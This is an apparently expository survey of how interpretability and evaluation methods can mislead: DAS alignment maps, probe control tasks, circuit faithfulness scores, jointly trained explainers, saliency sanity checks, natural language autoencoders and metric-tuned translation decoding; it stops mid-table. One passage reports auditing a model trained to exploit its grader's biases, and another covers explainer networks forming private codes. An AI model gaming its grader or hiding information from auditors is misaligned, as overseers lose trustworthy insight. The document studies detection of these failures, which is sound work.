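Suppose a researcher thinks h₁ is the network's copy of p. The base input is p = 0, q = 1 and the source input is p = 1, q = 1. In the algorithm, replacing the stored p with its source value changes the answer from false to true. In the network, the same swap changes h₁ from −0.34 to 0.60 and leaves h₂ at 0.94. The sum h₁ + h₂ is then 1.54, so the network still outputs "false" and fails the test.

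Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Here the network matches the algorithm on 15 of the 16 pairs of base and source, an IIA of 94%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a network that always output "false" would match on 12 of the 16, or 75%.

Rotating the hidden state back by 20 degrees makes its two coordinates exactly p and q. If the researcher then swaps the first coordinate and undoes the rotation, the output is right for all 16 pairs. The network did store the algorithm's variables, but it spread each of them over both neurons.

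### Training the map

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced, finds such rotations by gradient descent. It freezes the network and adjusts the rotation, called the alignment map, until swaps in the rotated coordinates produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts. The loss is the cross-entropy between the network's output after a swap and the algorithm's output, so training the map amounts to raising its IIA. Researchers still use the method. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which examines how a Llama model reasons about cyclic concepts, describes the same training objective.

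In the main experiment, a small network received two pairs of objects and had to output "true" if both pairs matched or neither did. DAS found a map with an IIA of 100% for an algorithm that checks each pair and then compares the two results. That figure was the best of three runs, measured on the data used to train the map. For another algorithm that also solves the task but stores only the identity of the first object, IIA stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. This contrast is better evidence than the 100% alone, since a search that could fit anything would have fitted the second algorithm too.

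The contrast was much smaller in an experiment where BERT judged whether one sentence implied another that differed by a single word. DAS reached 100% IIA for an algorithm that stores whether the first word entails the second, as "dog" entails "mammal", but it also reached 96% for one that stores only which word appeared in the first sentence. Geiger and colleagues then split the supposed entailment variable almost perfectly into separate representations of the two words. The perfect IIA therefore did not show that BERT represented the entailment relation itself.

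They also tried DAS on networks with random parameters, which performed at chance. The search could not raise IIA in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. They conclude that DAS cannot construct entirely new behaviours from random structure, but the result also shows that the search can exploit random structure in a large enough network.

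### Any algorithm in any network

DAS uses rotations, but the theory behind it, causal abstraction, allows any reversible map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without further restrictions a perfect map exists between any algorithm for a task and any network, provided that:

- the possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as texts and digital images can;
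- different inputs always produce different internal states, in every layer;
- every layer has some state that leads to each possible output;
- the network is deep and wide enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order;
- the network already solves the task.

The proof constructs a map that works something like a lookup table. Because each input produces a different internal state, the map can identify the input from the state and determine what the algorithm would output after any swap. It then sends the swapped state to an internal state from which the network gives that output. There are always enough unused states, because real-valued neurons have uncountably many and a countable set of inputs uses only countably many. A perfect IIA for such a map provides no evidence about which algorithm the network follows.

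The theorem doesn't guarantee that training can find the map, so Sutter and colleagues trained flexible non-linear maps, themselves reversible neural networks. In one task, a sentence introduces two people, one of them gives something to the other, and a language model has to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm checks the order in which the names appear. The maps reached an IIA of 100% on randomly initialised Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models never learned the task. Their IIA was lower after full training, when they had learned at least some language, than before training, when they had learned nothing.

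On the task with two pairs of objects, the most complex maps reached over 80% accuracy in random networks, where guessing gives 50%, so a flexible map can evidently compute much of the answer itself. The theorem does not cover these results because it applies only to networks that already solve the task.

Even non-linear maps did not fit every algorithm. IIA for the algorithm that stores the first object stayed near 50%. A map trained on 1,000 examples exceeded 99% on those examples, but one trained on 1.28 million never got above 55% on its training data. Sutter and colleagues think the map network was too small to learn the complicated function that the proof describes.

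The results also depended heavily on the choice of held-out data. In the main language experiment, the training and test sets shared names but no sentences. When the test sentences used new names, even complex maps could not align the algorithm with the random 410-million-parameter model. In the trained model, non-linear maps still reached 100% and linear ones did reasonably well. Testing on new names therefore ruled out a false explanation, though only on one task and one model size.

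### Restricting maps to linear ones

One defence of DAS is that researchers normally use it with rotations, which are linear and far less flexible than non-linear maps. The evidence partly supports this. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer non-linear map had nearly perfect IIA throughout training, even though the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. The linear map's IIA followed the model's own accuracy much more closely.

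Sutter and colleagues also trained small networks to follow a known algorithm, so they knew which algorithm each network used. Two algorithms solved the task, one computing "(a and b) or (b and c)" and the other "b and (a or c)". In the layer that training had targeted, linear maps gave a nearly perfect IIA for the algorithm the network had been trained to follow and about 65–75% for the other. Non-linear maps gave nearly perfect scores for both. But the test favoured linear maps, because training had forced each network to store the algorithm's variables in particular neurons. The result therefore does not show that ordinary training stores variables in a linear form.

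They reply that restricting maps to linear ones is itself an assumption about how networks encode information. If a network stores a variable non-linearly, a linear search may miss it, but an unrestricted search can find variables that the network doesn't use. They call this the non-linear representation dilemma and offer no general way to choose how complex a map should be. Even linear maps sometimes had an IIA higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that the maps had partly learned the task.

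The dilemma is more serious the more often networks store variables non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite work showing that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. But a circle lies in a plane, which a rotation can isolate, so DAS may still work in this case. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state that no causal variable is known to be non-linearly realised in a pretrained language model. This is somewhat reassuring, but researchers have mostly searched with linear maps, which are poorly suited to finding such variables.

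The same essay connects the problem to an older philosophical debate about when a physical system runs a program. Early accounts held that it does if its states can be mapped onto the program's states in the right order. "Triviality arguments" persuaded many philosophers that this condition was too easy to meet and that only some mappings should count. The essay suggests approaching the question through generalisation and prediction, as the test with new names does in a simple form.

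The choice of map also affects claims about where a network stores a variable. On the object task, IIA fell sharply in the third layer with linear maps but not with non-linear ones, so the drop doesn't establish that the network no longer represented the separate comparisons there. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that even exact agreement under interventions doesn't establish where a network represents each variable.

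### Control tasks for probes

Researchers had a similar argument about probes, which are classifiers trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's internal states. A flexible probe can learn the task itself instead of revealing what the network represents. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each distinct word a random label from the same set of 45 parts of speech. Each word kept its label in every sentence. Grammar is no help in predicting these labels, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined

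selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

and compared probes on ELMo, an early language model:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

These probes score almost the same on the real task, but the control task shows that the large one could have reached its score mostly by memorising words. Judging by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

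Selectivity has its own weaknesses. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its prompt-based probe scored 74.5% on a control task, which would have made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but other tests in the paper pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper questions the assumption that representations cannot encode random labels. Each label is a fixed function of the word, and most representations contain the word's identity, so a high control score may reflect the representation as well as the probe.

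*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still recommends selectivity and treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. That goes a little too far, because a selective probe may be detecting something correlated with the property, and the network may not use either.

Newer control tasks target a specific shortcut that a probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. One control gives all states at the same position a single random label, which measures how much position alone could explain. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same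 position. All 50 probes at the layers studied in the main text beat this second control. Their AUROC (the probability that a probe ranks a successful state above an unsuccessful one) was higher by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another.

Researchers can apply the same subtraction to alignment maps by also training a map on a random network or for a wrong algorithm. On the language task, the non-linear map's advantage over a random network would be 100 − 100, or zero. In the original DAS experiments, the proposed algorithm's advantage over the rival algorithm was about 50 points on the object task but only 4 on the BERT task.

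### Faithfulness scores for circuits

Another kind of explanation identifies a circuit, a small set of a network's components and connections that is supposed to perform a particular task. To test a circuit, researchers let its connections work normally and replace the signals on all the others. Resampling replaces them with signals recorded while the model processed another prompt, called the donor. Mean ablation uses average signals over many prompts, and zero ablation uses zeros. Researchers then measure faithfulness, or how well the circuit preserves the full model's output.

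Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, mainly used a score based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are:

faithfulness = −average over prompts of Σ p log(p/q)

Here p is the full model's probability for each possible output and q is the circuit's. A perfect circuit scores 0, and worse ones have negative scores. Discovery methods can use faithfulness to decide which connections to keep, and researchers also use it to judge the finished circuit.

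A circuit can score better than another while matching fewer of the model's answers. Suppose a model chooses between two answers on each of two prompts, and gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.90 on the first and 0.55 on the second. Circuit A gives each of those answers 0.60, so it makes the same choices as the model. Circuit B gives them 0.90 and 0.45, so it matches the model exactly on the first prompt but chooses the other answer on the second. The average divergence from the model is 0.116 for A and 0.010 for B, so B scores better on faithfulness even though it reproduces only half of the model's answers.

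Geng and colleagues call this misranking and measured how often it happens in practice. They ran four discovery methods 30 times on each of four language-model tasks, such as naming the recipient of a gift or completing a range of years. Every circuit for a task had the same size. They computed faithfulness on 100 prompts and then checked, on 100 others, how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model. (For the task with years, they checked whether the answer was valid.) They then compared pairs of circuits found by the same method for the same task:

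| Method | Misranked, resampling | Average loss in those pairs | Misranked, mean ablation | Misranked, zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 points | 18.8% | 42.9% |

EAP and EAP-IG use gradients to estimate how much each connection matters, ACDC removes connections and measures the effect, and Edge-SP learns which connections to keep.

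Faithfulness under resampling was informative, because a score unrelated to behaviour would have misranked more pairs, about half of those that were not tied. The losses were also small. One or two points on 100 prompts is one or two answers, so some of these reversals may be due to chance differences between the two sets of prompts. Other losses were too large to explain this way. In a separate experiment, Geng and colleagues made circuits by randomly exchanging parts of published ones, and 333 of the 2,879 reversals under resampling involved losses of at least five points.

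The circuits with random exchanges had lower misranking rates, between 4.4% and 7.8% under resampling. This may be because searching for a high score makes the score a less reliable measure of the results. The random exchanges also produced circuits of very different quality, some agreeing with the model 99% of the time and others less than half the time, and pairs that differ this much are easy to rank. The comparison cannot separate these two explanations.

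Using several faithfulness scores helped only a little. Geng and colleagues also computed two scores based on the gap between correct and incorrect answers. All three scores ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons among discovered circuits, counting each pair once per type of replacement. The scores came from the same runs with the same replaced signals, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

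### Restoring the replaced signals

Geng and colleagues attribute the misranking partly to what they call context distortion. A circuit's components still receive some signals from outside the circuit, and replacing those signals changes what the components compute. A circuit may then score well because it tolerates the replacements rather than because it captures how the model normally works.

To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs in which the circuit with the higher faithfulness score was at least half a point worse and the reversal appeared on both sets of prompts. They restored some of the full model's signals on the excluded connections and checked whether the better circuit now scored higher on faithfulness. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random selections of connections, ten at each of five sizes. They counted a repair only if the same selection corrected the ranking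 on both sets of prompts.

This worked for 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that came from resampling. Restoring about 5% of the groups of excluded connections was enough in 60 cases. The circuits didn't change, so the ranking can depend on a few replaced signals.

The 96 repairs are weaker evidence that distortion systematically favours worse circuits, because the search had many chances to succeed. If each restoration re-drew the ranking at random on each set of prompts, it would be right on both sets a quarter of the time, and at least one of ten attempts would succeed with probability 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%. A good null baseline would run the same search on correctly ranked pairs and count how many it reverses. If it reversed nearly all of them too, the 96 repairs would mainly show that rankings are fragile.

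### A partly independent validator

The behavioural test used new prompts and compared answers instead of probabilities, but it ran each circuit under resampling, the same kind of replacement used in the main faithfulness score. A circuit that works well with donor signals could therefore do well on both without resembling the model's normal computation, so agreement between them is weak evidence that the circuit is right. Disagreement is more informative, because the score and the test gave different results despite sharing a method.

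This argument doesn't apply to the higher misranking rates under mean and zero ablation. In those cases, the score and the validator used different kinds of replacement, which may account for part of the disagreement. A validator based on zero ablation might have made the zero-ablation scores look better and the resampling scores look worse.

Resampling can also distort the validator. The published circuit for completing the documentation of Python functions reproduced only 34% of the model's answers in this test. This could be because the circuit lacks important connections, or because the donor signals disrupt a circuit that works normally inside the full model.

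Better behaviour does not identify the true mechanism either. Geng and colleagues also tested ten small networks built to carry out known computations. The known circuits reproduced between 97.3% and 100% of the networks' answers. On average, EAP-IG circuits of the same size did at least as well in all ten networks and better in nine. The EAP-IG circuits may contain the true mechanism plus some well-chosen extra connections, since matching the known circuits' size left room for extras. In one network, the paper's conversion had expanded the known circuit from 30 connections to 587 to preserve everything its components contributed. The behavioural test cannot distinguish a circuit that contains the true mechanism from one that reaches the same answers by a different mechanism, so Geng and colleagues claim only that faithfulness misranks behaviour. In these ten networks, researchers could check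 the mechanism more directly by comparing each discovered circuit's connections with the 9 to 30 connections in the known circuit before conversion.

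## Explanations trained together with their own test

When researchers search for a circuit or an alignment map, the network they are explaining stays fixed. Other methods train an explanation together with the model that scores it. That model can then learn to give high scores to explanations that would be uninformative to anyone else.

### Selectors that signal the answer

L2X and INVASE are two popular methods that explain a classification by picking out a few features of the input, such as pixels in an image. One network, the selector, sees the whole input and chooses the features. Another, the predictor, sees only those features and predicts the class. Training adjusts both networks to maximise

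average of log P(correct class | chosen features) − λ × number of chosen features

(L2X fixes the number of features instead of penalising it.) If the predictor is accurate, users conclude that the selector has found the features that matter.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) showed that the choice of features can reveal the class to the predictor. Suppose a set of images is split evenly between classes A and B, and pixels 1 and 2 are the same shade of grey in every image. The selector shows the predictor pixel 1 for class A and pixel 2 for class B. The predictor learns this code and is right every time, although neither pixel's value carries any information about the class.

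Suppose that pixel 3 is white in 90% of class A images and 10% of class B images. Always showing pixel 3 would be a genuine explanation, but the predictor could be right only 90% of the time. The first term of the objective would be −0.33, compared with 0 for the code. Both solutions show one pixel, so training favours the code.

Testing on new images doesn't reveal the problem, because the selector uses the same code on them. An older check, ROAR, trains a fresh predictor on the selected features, but as Jethani and colleagues point out, that predictor can learn the code too. They also proved that if the input fully determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution to the penalised objective never shows more than one feature. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, L2X reached 96.0% accuracy by showing a single pixel, compared with 97.8% for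 a network that saw the whole image.

The same trick can hide a feature that matters. In one of their examples, a blood test determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is the better guide to a patient's risk of dying. A selector can show the scan for some patients and the X-ray for others, so that its choice encodes the blood test result for the predictor. The blood test then never appears in the explanation, although it matters for every patient.

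### An evaluator trained on random masks

As a remedy, Jethani and colleagues train a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on inputs in which a coin toss decides whether to hide each feature. These masks have nothing to do with the class, so the evaluator can learn only from the values of the visible features. In the toy case, its accuracy would be 50% on the coded pixels and 90% on pixel 3. They also built an explainer, REAL-X, whose predictor learns from random masks in the same way. BASE-X, a control, uses REAL-X's optimisation method but trains the selector and predictor jointly. These are the results on MNIST:

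| Explainer | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's selections gave the evaluator almost no useful information, since guessing among ten digits is right about 10% of the time. But the evaluator may slightly underrate L2X. A random mask leaves about 392 of the 784 pixels visible, so EVAL-X would practically never have been trained on an image with only one visible pixel.

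REAL-X also has an advantage, because its predictor and EVAL-X share a training procedure. Two radiologists provided a check without this overlap by ranking the four methods' explanations of 50 chest X-rays. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best was BASE-X at 2.29. The radiologists judged whether the visible regions were enough for a diagnosis, which is not quite the same as whether the network relied on them.

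A separate evaluator doesn't rule out every way of encoding the label in an explanation. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) showed that simple methods of encoding the label can achieve optimal EVAL-X scores. One way a selector could exploit a correctly trained evaluator is to show it only evidence for the right class. Suppose an image has ten pixels, each of which independently points to the right class 60% of the time. A selector that has already worked out the class can show a pixel that points to it. Such a pixel exists in 1 − 0.4¹⁰, or 99.99%, of images, so the evaluator is almost always right. Its confidence is still only 60%, and this mismatch would be a warning that the answer had influenced the selection.

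### Heatmaps trained to be consistent

Researchers can also add a term to a classifier's training objective that rewards certain properties in its explanations. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) studied this with brain scans in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*. They used Grad-CAM heatmaps as explanations, which use gradients to highlight the regions that support a prediction. The extra term rewards heatmaps that flip or crop in the same way as the scan. Training did not use radiologists' outlines of the tumours.

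The data were 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients with one of three types of tumour. The team split the patients into five folds, with all of a patient's slices in the same fold, and trained each network with a single random seed. They compared networks trained with and without the consistency term using five tests:

- The Pointing Game counts how often the heatmap's brightest pixel lies inside the tumour outline.
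- Relevance mass is the share of the heatmap's total brightness that lies inside the outline.
- Insertion restores pixels to a baseline image, most highlighted first, and rewards an early rise in the network's confidence.
- Deletion alters pixels in the same order and gives a lower, better score if confidence falls early.
- Region removal takes out whole regions, most highlighted first, and gives a higher score for a faster fall in confidence.

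| Test | Ordinary training | With consistency term |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing Game | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Relevance mass | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Region removal | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The heatmaps moved towards the tumours, but the three tests of faithfulness gave conflicting results on whether the heatmaps better showed what the network used. The changes in insertion and deletion scores were also smaller than the standard deviations across folds (0.06 to 0.07).

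The insertion and deletion scores both rose by 0.05, so the gap between them stayed at 0.37. A network that is more confident about altered images would show the same pattern, whatever its heatmaps highlighted. Scoring random heatmaps on both networks would test this explanation.

More overlap with the tumour may not be desirable in an explanation of these networks. Akter and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a classifier can identify the tumour type in this dataset from parts of the image outside the tumour. If a network does this, a faithful heatmap should highlight those parts. With the consistency term, accuracy for pituitary tumours was about 94%, but the heatmap's brightest pixel fell inside the tumour in only 13% of images.

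They advise researchers who train for a property to measure it directly, and not to count an improvement in it as evidence of another property. The study itself omits this direct measurement, as the paper acknowledges. It shows a few flipped scans but reports no consistency score. Such a score would establish whether the training worked, but a consistent heatmap can still highlight the wrong thing.

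Insertion and deletion tests have their own weakness, which is that they feed the network images unlike any it normally receives. Hsia and colleagues exploited this weakness in a similar test for text, which measures how far a classifier's confidence falls when the highlighted words are removed. They added a detector that recognised texts with words missing and changed the classifier's confidence accordingly. On film reviews, the score for one method rose from 0.18 to 0.89, although the predictions and explanations for complete reviews stayed the same. With the detector, even randomly highlighted words scored 0.65, while the best method without it scored 0.38. Ordinary training doesn't add such a detector, but the experiment shows how much these scores depend on a model's behaviour outside normal use.

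### Randomising the network behind a saliency map

Heatmaps of this kind are called saliency maps, and most come from applying a formula to a trained network. They can look convincing for reasons unrelated to what the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two null baselines to detect this. One replaces some or all of the network's parameters with random values. The other trains a network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them. If the maps hardly change, they cannot be explaining what the original network learned.

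*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two methods fully passed, and that most methods produced much the same map of a handwritten zero after the model was trained on random labels. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists guided backpropagation, which traces a prediction back to individual pixels, among the methods that failed.

Later work showed that a method can fail for other reasons. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted that object, and its maps clearly differed from those it produced for a random network. A picture of a single digit may be a poor test because there is little else to highlight.

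Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further problems. First, randomising only the top layers leaves the lower ones intact, so anything the lower layers ignore should stay dark in the map. In a network whose connections skip layers, even the outputs before and after randomisation were correlated, so a faithful map should have stayed similar. Second, maps usually score higher the more they change after randomisation, and pure noise scores almost perfectly. Passing is therefore weak evidence that a map is faithful. Failing is more informative if researchers check how much the randomised network's outputs have changed.

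### Descriptions of activations in words

A newer kind of explanation, in which one language model describes another's activations in English, also uses joint training. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used two adapted copies of the model under study. The describer turns an activation into a short text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. Training rewards both for a small reconstruction error, much as L2X rewards its selector and predictor for accuracy. The reconstructions explained 60–80% of the variance in activations from three Claude models. The paper acknowledges that the objective does not require the text to be readable or to relate in meaning to the activation.

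Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that successful reconstruction shows only that a text identifies an activation, not that the text describes the activation accurately. A library shelf mark, for example, identifies a book without describing its contents. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) similarly notes that an audit based on the reconstruction score depends only on the describer and reconstructor.

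An experiment in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) supports this argument. Describers normally start by imitating Claude's summaries of the source texts, but the experiment started one on deliberately false summaries. After training, it explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a normal describer, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Training also reduced the normal describer's share of plausible claims from 21% to 7.6%. The describer that started on false summaries may have scored well partly because even those summaries usually quoted the last word of the source text correctly. A describer that started from only the paragraph about the end of the text still explained 67% of the variance.

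These describers were for a small model. Anthropic's describer for Claude Opus 4.6 did better, though it explained less of the variance (61%). Of its claims, 64% of those about a text's theme and 24% of those about details were plausible.

The describer and reconstructor can also develop a private code. For example, the describer might write "mirror" whenever a story contains a lamp, and the reconstructor might learn to read "mirror" as a lamp. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested for this using artificial stories and marketplace scenes with known contents, and found codes in all five standard training runs. Changing a coded claim damaged the reconstruction 53–89% of the time with the original reconstructor, but only 8–23% with one trained separately. The separate reconstructor still relied on true claims, so the difference was not simply due to it being a worse reconstructor.

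Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which they took as evidence against such codes. These tests can detect a code in the wording or order, but they would miss one made of false claims because they preserve meaning, so "mirror" still means "mirror" after a faithful translation. The separately trained reconstructor is therefore a better check.

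Dingeto also tested a publicly released describer for a real model by changing specific claims in its descriptions one at a time. Only about 2% of the claims clearly affected the reconstruction. The true figure is probably higher, because a related control detected a topic known to be in the activations only 28% of the time.

A description can become more useful and less truthful during the same training run. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) used separate language-model judges to measure how much information a description conveyed, whether the source text supported it and how well it was written. In three open models, descriptions got better at distinguishing closely related texts, but unsupported claims and writing defects also increased. An index of these two faults correlated with explained variance,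 the reconstruction score, at 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90. The score can therefore rise while truthfulness falls. This doesn't show that better reconstruction causes the faults, since both could increase with training time. By contrast, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had earlier found a roughly constant rate of false claims in their own models.

Tests with known answers can show when further training stops helping. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that all their scores improved over the first 100 of 500 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at indicating when a book was written and which technique was used to reach a mathematical answer.

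### Whether the describer reads or guesses

Even a true description may come from the describer's own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), using describers that answer questions such as which currency a country uses. As a baseline, they gave an ordinary model the question and the target's input text, but no activations. For Llama, the baseline and the better describer both scored 64%, while for Ministral the baseline scored 68% and the describer 61%. Correct answers to these questions therefore cannot show that a describer has learned anything about the target beyond its input.

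The same problem affects activation oracles, which describe activations by answering questions about them. Karvonen and colleagues trained these oracles on a wider range of tasks in *Activation Oracles* (2025). *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can do well by reconstructing the surrounding text from an activation and answering from that text.

To separate the two sources of knowledge, Li and colleagues taught a target model facts about invented people with invented attributes. The describers, which had never seen these facts, scored zero on every attribute. In the reverse experiment, only the describer had learned the facts. It still reported them when reading activations from a target that had never learned them, and the trained method averaged 27% accuracy. Some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible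 values, but guesses also come from the describer rather than from the target's activations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested natural language autoencoders on a model trained to exploit supposed biases in the system that graded it. The model had learned about these biases from documents describing a fictional Oxford study. Auditing agents that could read the autoencoder's descriptions found the root cause of the model's behavior even without access to the training data. But the describer was a copy of the audited model, so it had learned about the fictional study too. An auditor may not care whether the information came from the audited model or the describer, but the result doesn't establish that the describer read it from the activations.

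Other cases have better outside support. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions suggested that it had taken the user for a Russian speaker. This led the team to look for and find faulty training examples that paired translated English prompts with replies in the original language. These examples count as outside support because the reconstruction objective could not have put them in the training data.

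Descriptions can also beat the text-only baseline. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify a writer's native language or age group, or the period of a book. For almost every wording of the questions, the model was more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text. This shows that the descriptions contained information the model did not report when asked directly. It does not show whether the model had already made the inference or the describer made it from traces of the text.

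## Optimising one metric and reporting a related one

Most developers know that a metric is unreliable for evaluating a system tuned on it, so they report a second metric that played no part in the tuning. Like a separately trained evaluator, the second metric helps only if its errors differ from those of the one used in training. If both metrics overrate the same outputs, tuning on the first also inflates scores on the second.

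### How much the second metric inherits

Suppose a system can produce many outputs, each with a true quality q. The tuning metric gives M = q + e and the validator gives W = q + u, where e and u are errors. Suppose also that q, e and u are jointly Gaussian, so each follows a bell curve and any relationships between them are linear. The errors are uncorrelated with q but have correlation r with each other.

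Under these assumptions, selecting outputs whose M is higher by D raises any other quantity, on average, by D times its covariance with M, divided by the variance of M. The covariance with M is var(q) for true quality and var(q) + r·sd(e)·sd(u) for the validator. Therefore

expected true gain = D × var(q) / (var(q) + var(e))

expected validator gain = D × (var(q) + r·sd(e)·sd(u)) / (var(q) + var(e))

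If all three variances are 1 and selection raises M by 2, true quality rises by 1. The validator's score rises by 1 when r is 0, by 1.5 when r is 0.5 and by 2 when r is 1. If r is −0.5, the score rises by only 0.5, which understates the true gain.

The validator's score can rise when the outputs have not improved. If all the outputs are equally good, var(q) is 0 and selection cannot raise true quality. With D = 2 and r = 0.5, W still rises by 1, the same increase that a validator with independent errors would show if true quality rose by 1.

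W's expected gain is also D times the slope of a line fitted to W against M on ordinary outputs, so a developer could predict it before tuning anything. If W then rises by the predicted amount, the developer has learned only that the two metrics are still related in the same way, and can't tell how much of that relation comes from quality. For example, the two metrics correlate at 0.75 if all the variances are 1 and r is 0.5. They also correlate at 0.75 if quality has a variance of 3 and the errors are independent, each with a variance of 1. With D = 2, W rises by 1.5 in both cases, but true quality rises by 1 in the first and 1.5 in the second. The developer can tell the two cases apart only by measuring quality itself, for example with human ratings.

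### Where the Gaussian model fails

The formulas give gains over the system's average output. Users may already be getting better output than that, in which case part of the true gain only brings them up to what they already have.

The formulas also imply that true quality keeps rising in proportion to D, which is most likely to be wrong under heavy search. Real metrics make occasional large errors that the Gaussian model doesn't account for. Suppose one output in 1,000 has a flaw that puts its true quality 2 points below average but raises its metric score above that of every output without the flaw. With variances of 1 for the other outputs, choosing the best of 10 raises true quality by about 1.06 on average, because the flaw seldom appears. Among 1,000 outputs it appears 63% of the time, and the average true gain is about −0.4, whereas the Gaussian model predicts 2.3. If the validator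 has the same weakness, its score will keep rising even as true quality falls.

Training on a metric changes which outputs the system produces, so two metrics whose errors were nearly independent on the old outputs may have strongly correlated errors on the new ones.

### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Machine translation is a good place to test this because researchers have many metrics and large collections of human ratings. Lexical metrics, such as BLEU and chrF, count the words or characters that a translation shares with a human translation, called the reference. Neural metrics, such as COMET, BLEURT and MetricX, are networks trained to predict human ratings. Quality-estimation metrics, such as CometKiwi, are neural metrics that need no reference.

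Translation systems can use a metric to choose their own output. One popular method is minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, which Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, carried out as follows:

1. Draw 100 translations of a sentence from the model, picking each next token at random according to the model's probabilities.
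2. Score each translation with the metric against each of the others, treating the other one as if it were the reference.
3. Average the scores for each translation.
4. Output the translation with the highest average.

In minimum Bayes risk decoding, the risk is the expected loss from choosing a translation when the correct one is unknown. The system uses the model's own samples in place of the correct translation, so the least risky choice is the sample with the highest average similarity to the others. Suppose there are three samples, and the metric gives A and B a similarity of 0.8, A and C 0.6, and B and C 0.3. The averages are 0.70 for A, 0.55 for B and 0.45 for C, so the system outputs A. A simpler alternative, quality-estimation decoding, scores each sample once without a reference and outputs the one with the best score.

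Amrhein and Sennrich used MBR decoding to look for flaws in COMET. In one German sentence, a musician left a band in 1970, but the translation chosen with COMET gave the year as 1980. They saw several such cases, even though most of the sampled translations had the right number. Genuine errors made up 4.4% of all the numbers in the source texts and chosen translations when they chose by BLEU, 7.2% with one version of COMET and 16.6% with another. In an earlier test, COMET had mostly scored a correct translation higher than a copy with the numbers swapped, so the search found a weakness that this simpler test had missed. Retraining COMET on synthetic examples of these mistakes reduced the errors but didn't eliminate them.

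### What human raters thought

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tested whether a second metric can judge MBR decoding. They drew 128 translations per text from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and chose among them with many different metrics. For comparison they used greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step. These are average scores over 14 language pairs:

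| Metric used for evaluation | Greedy | Chosen by MetricX |
|---|---|---|
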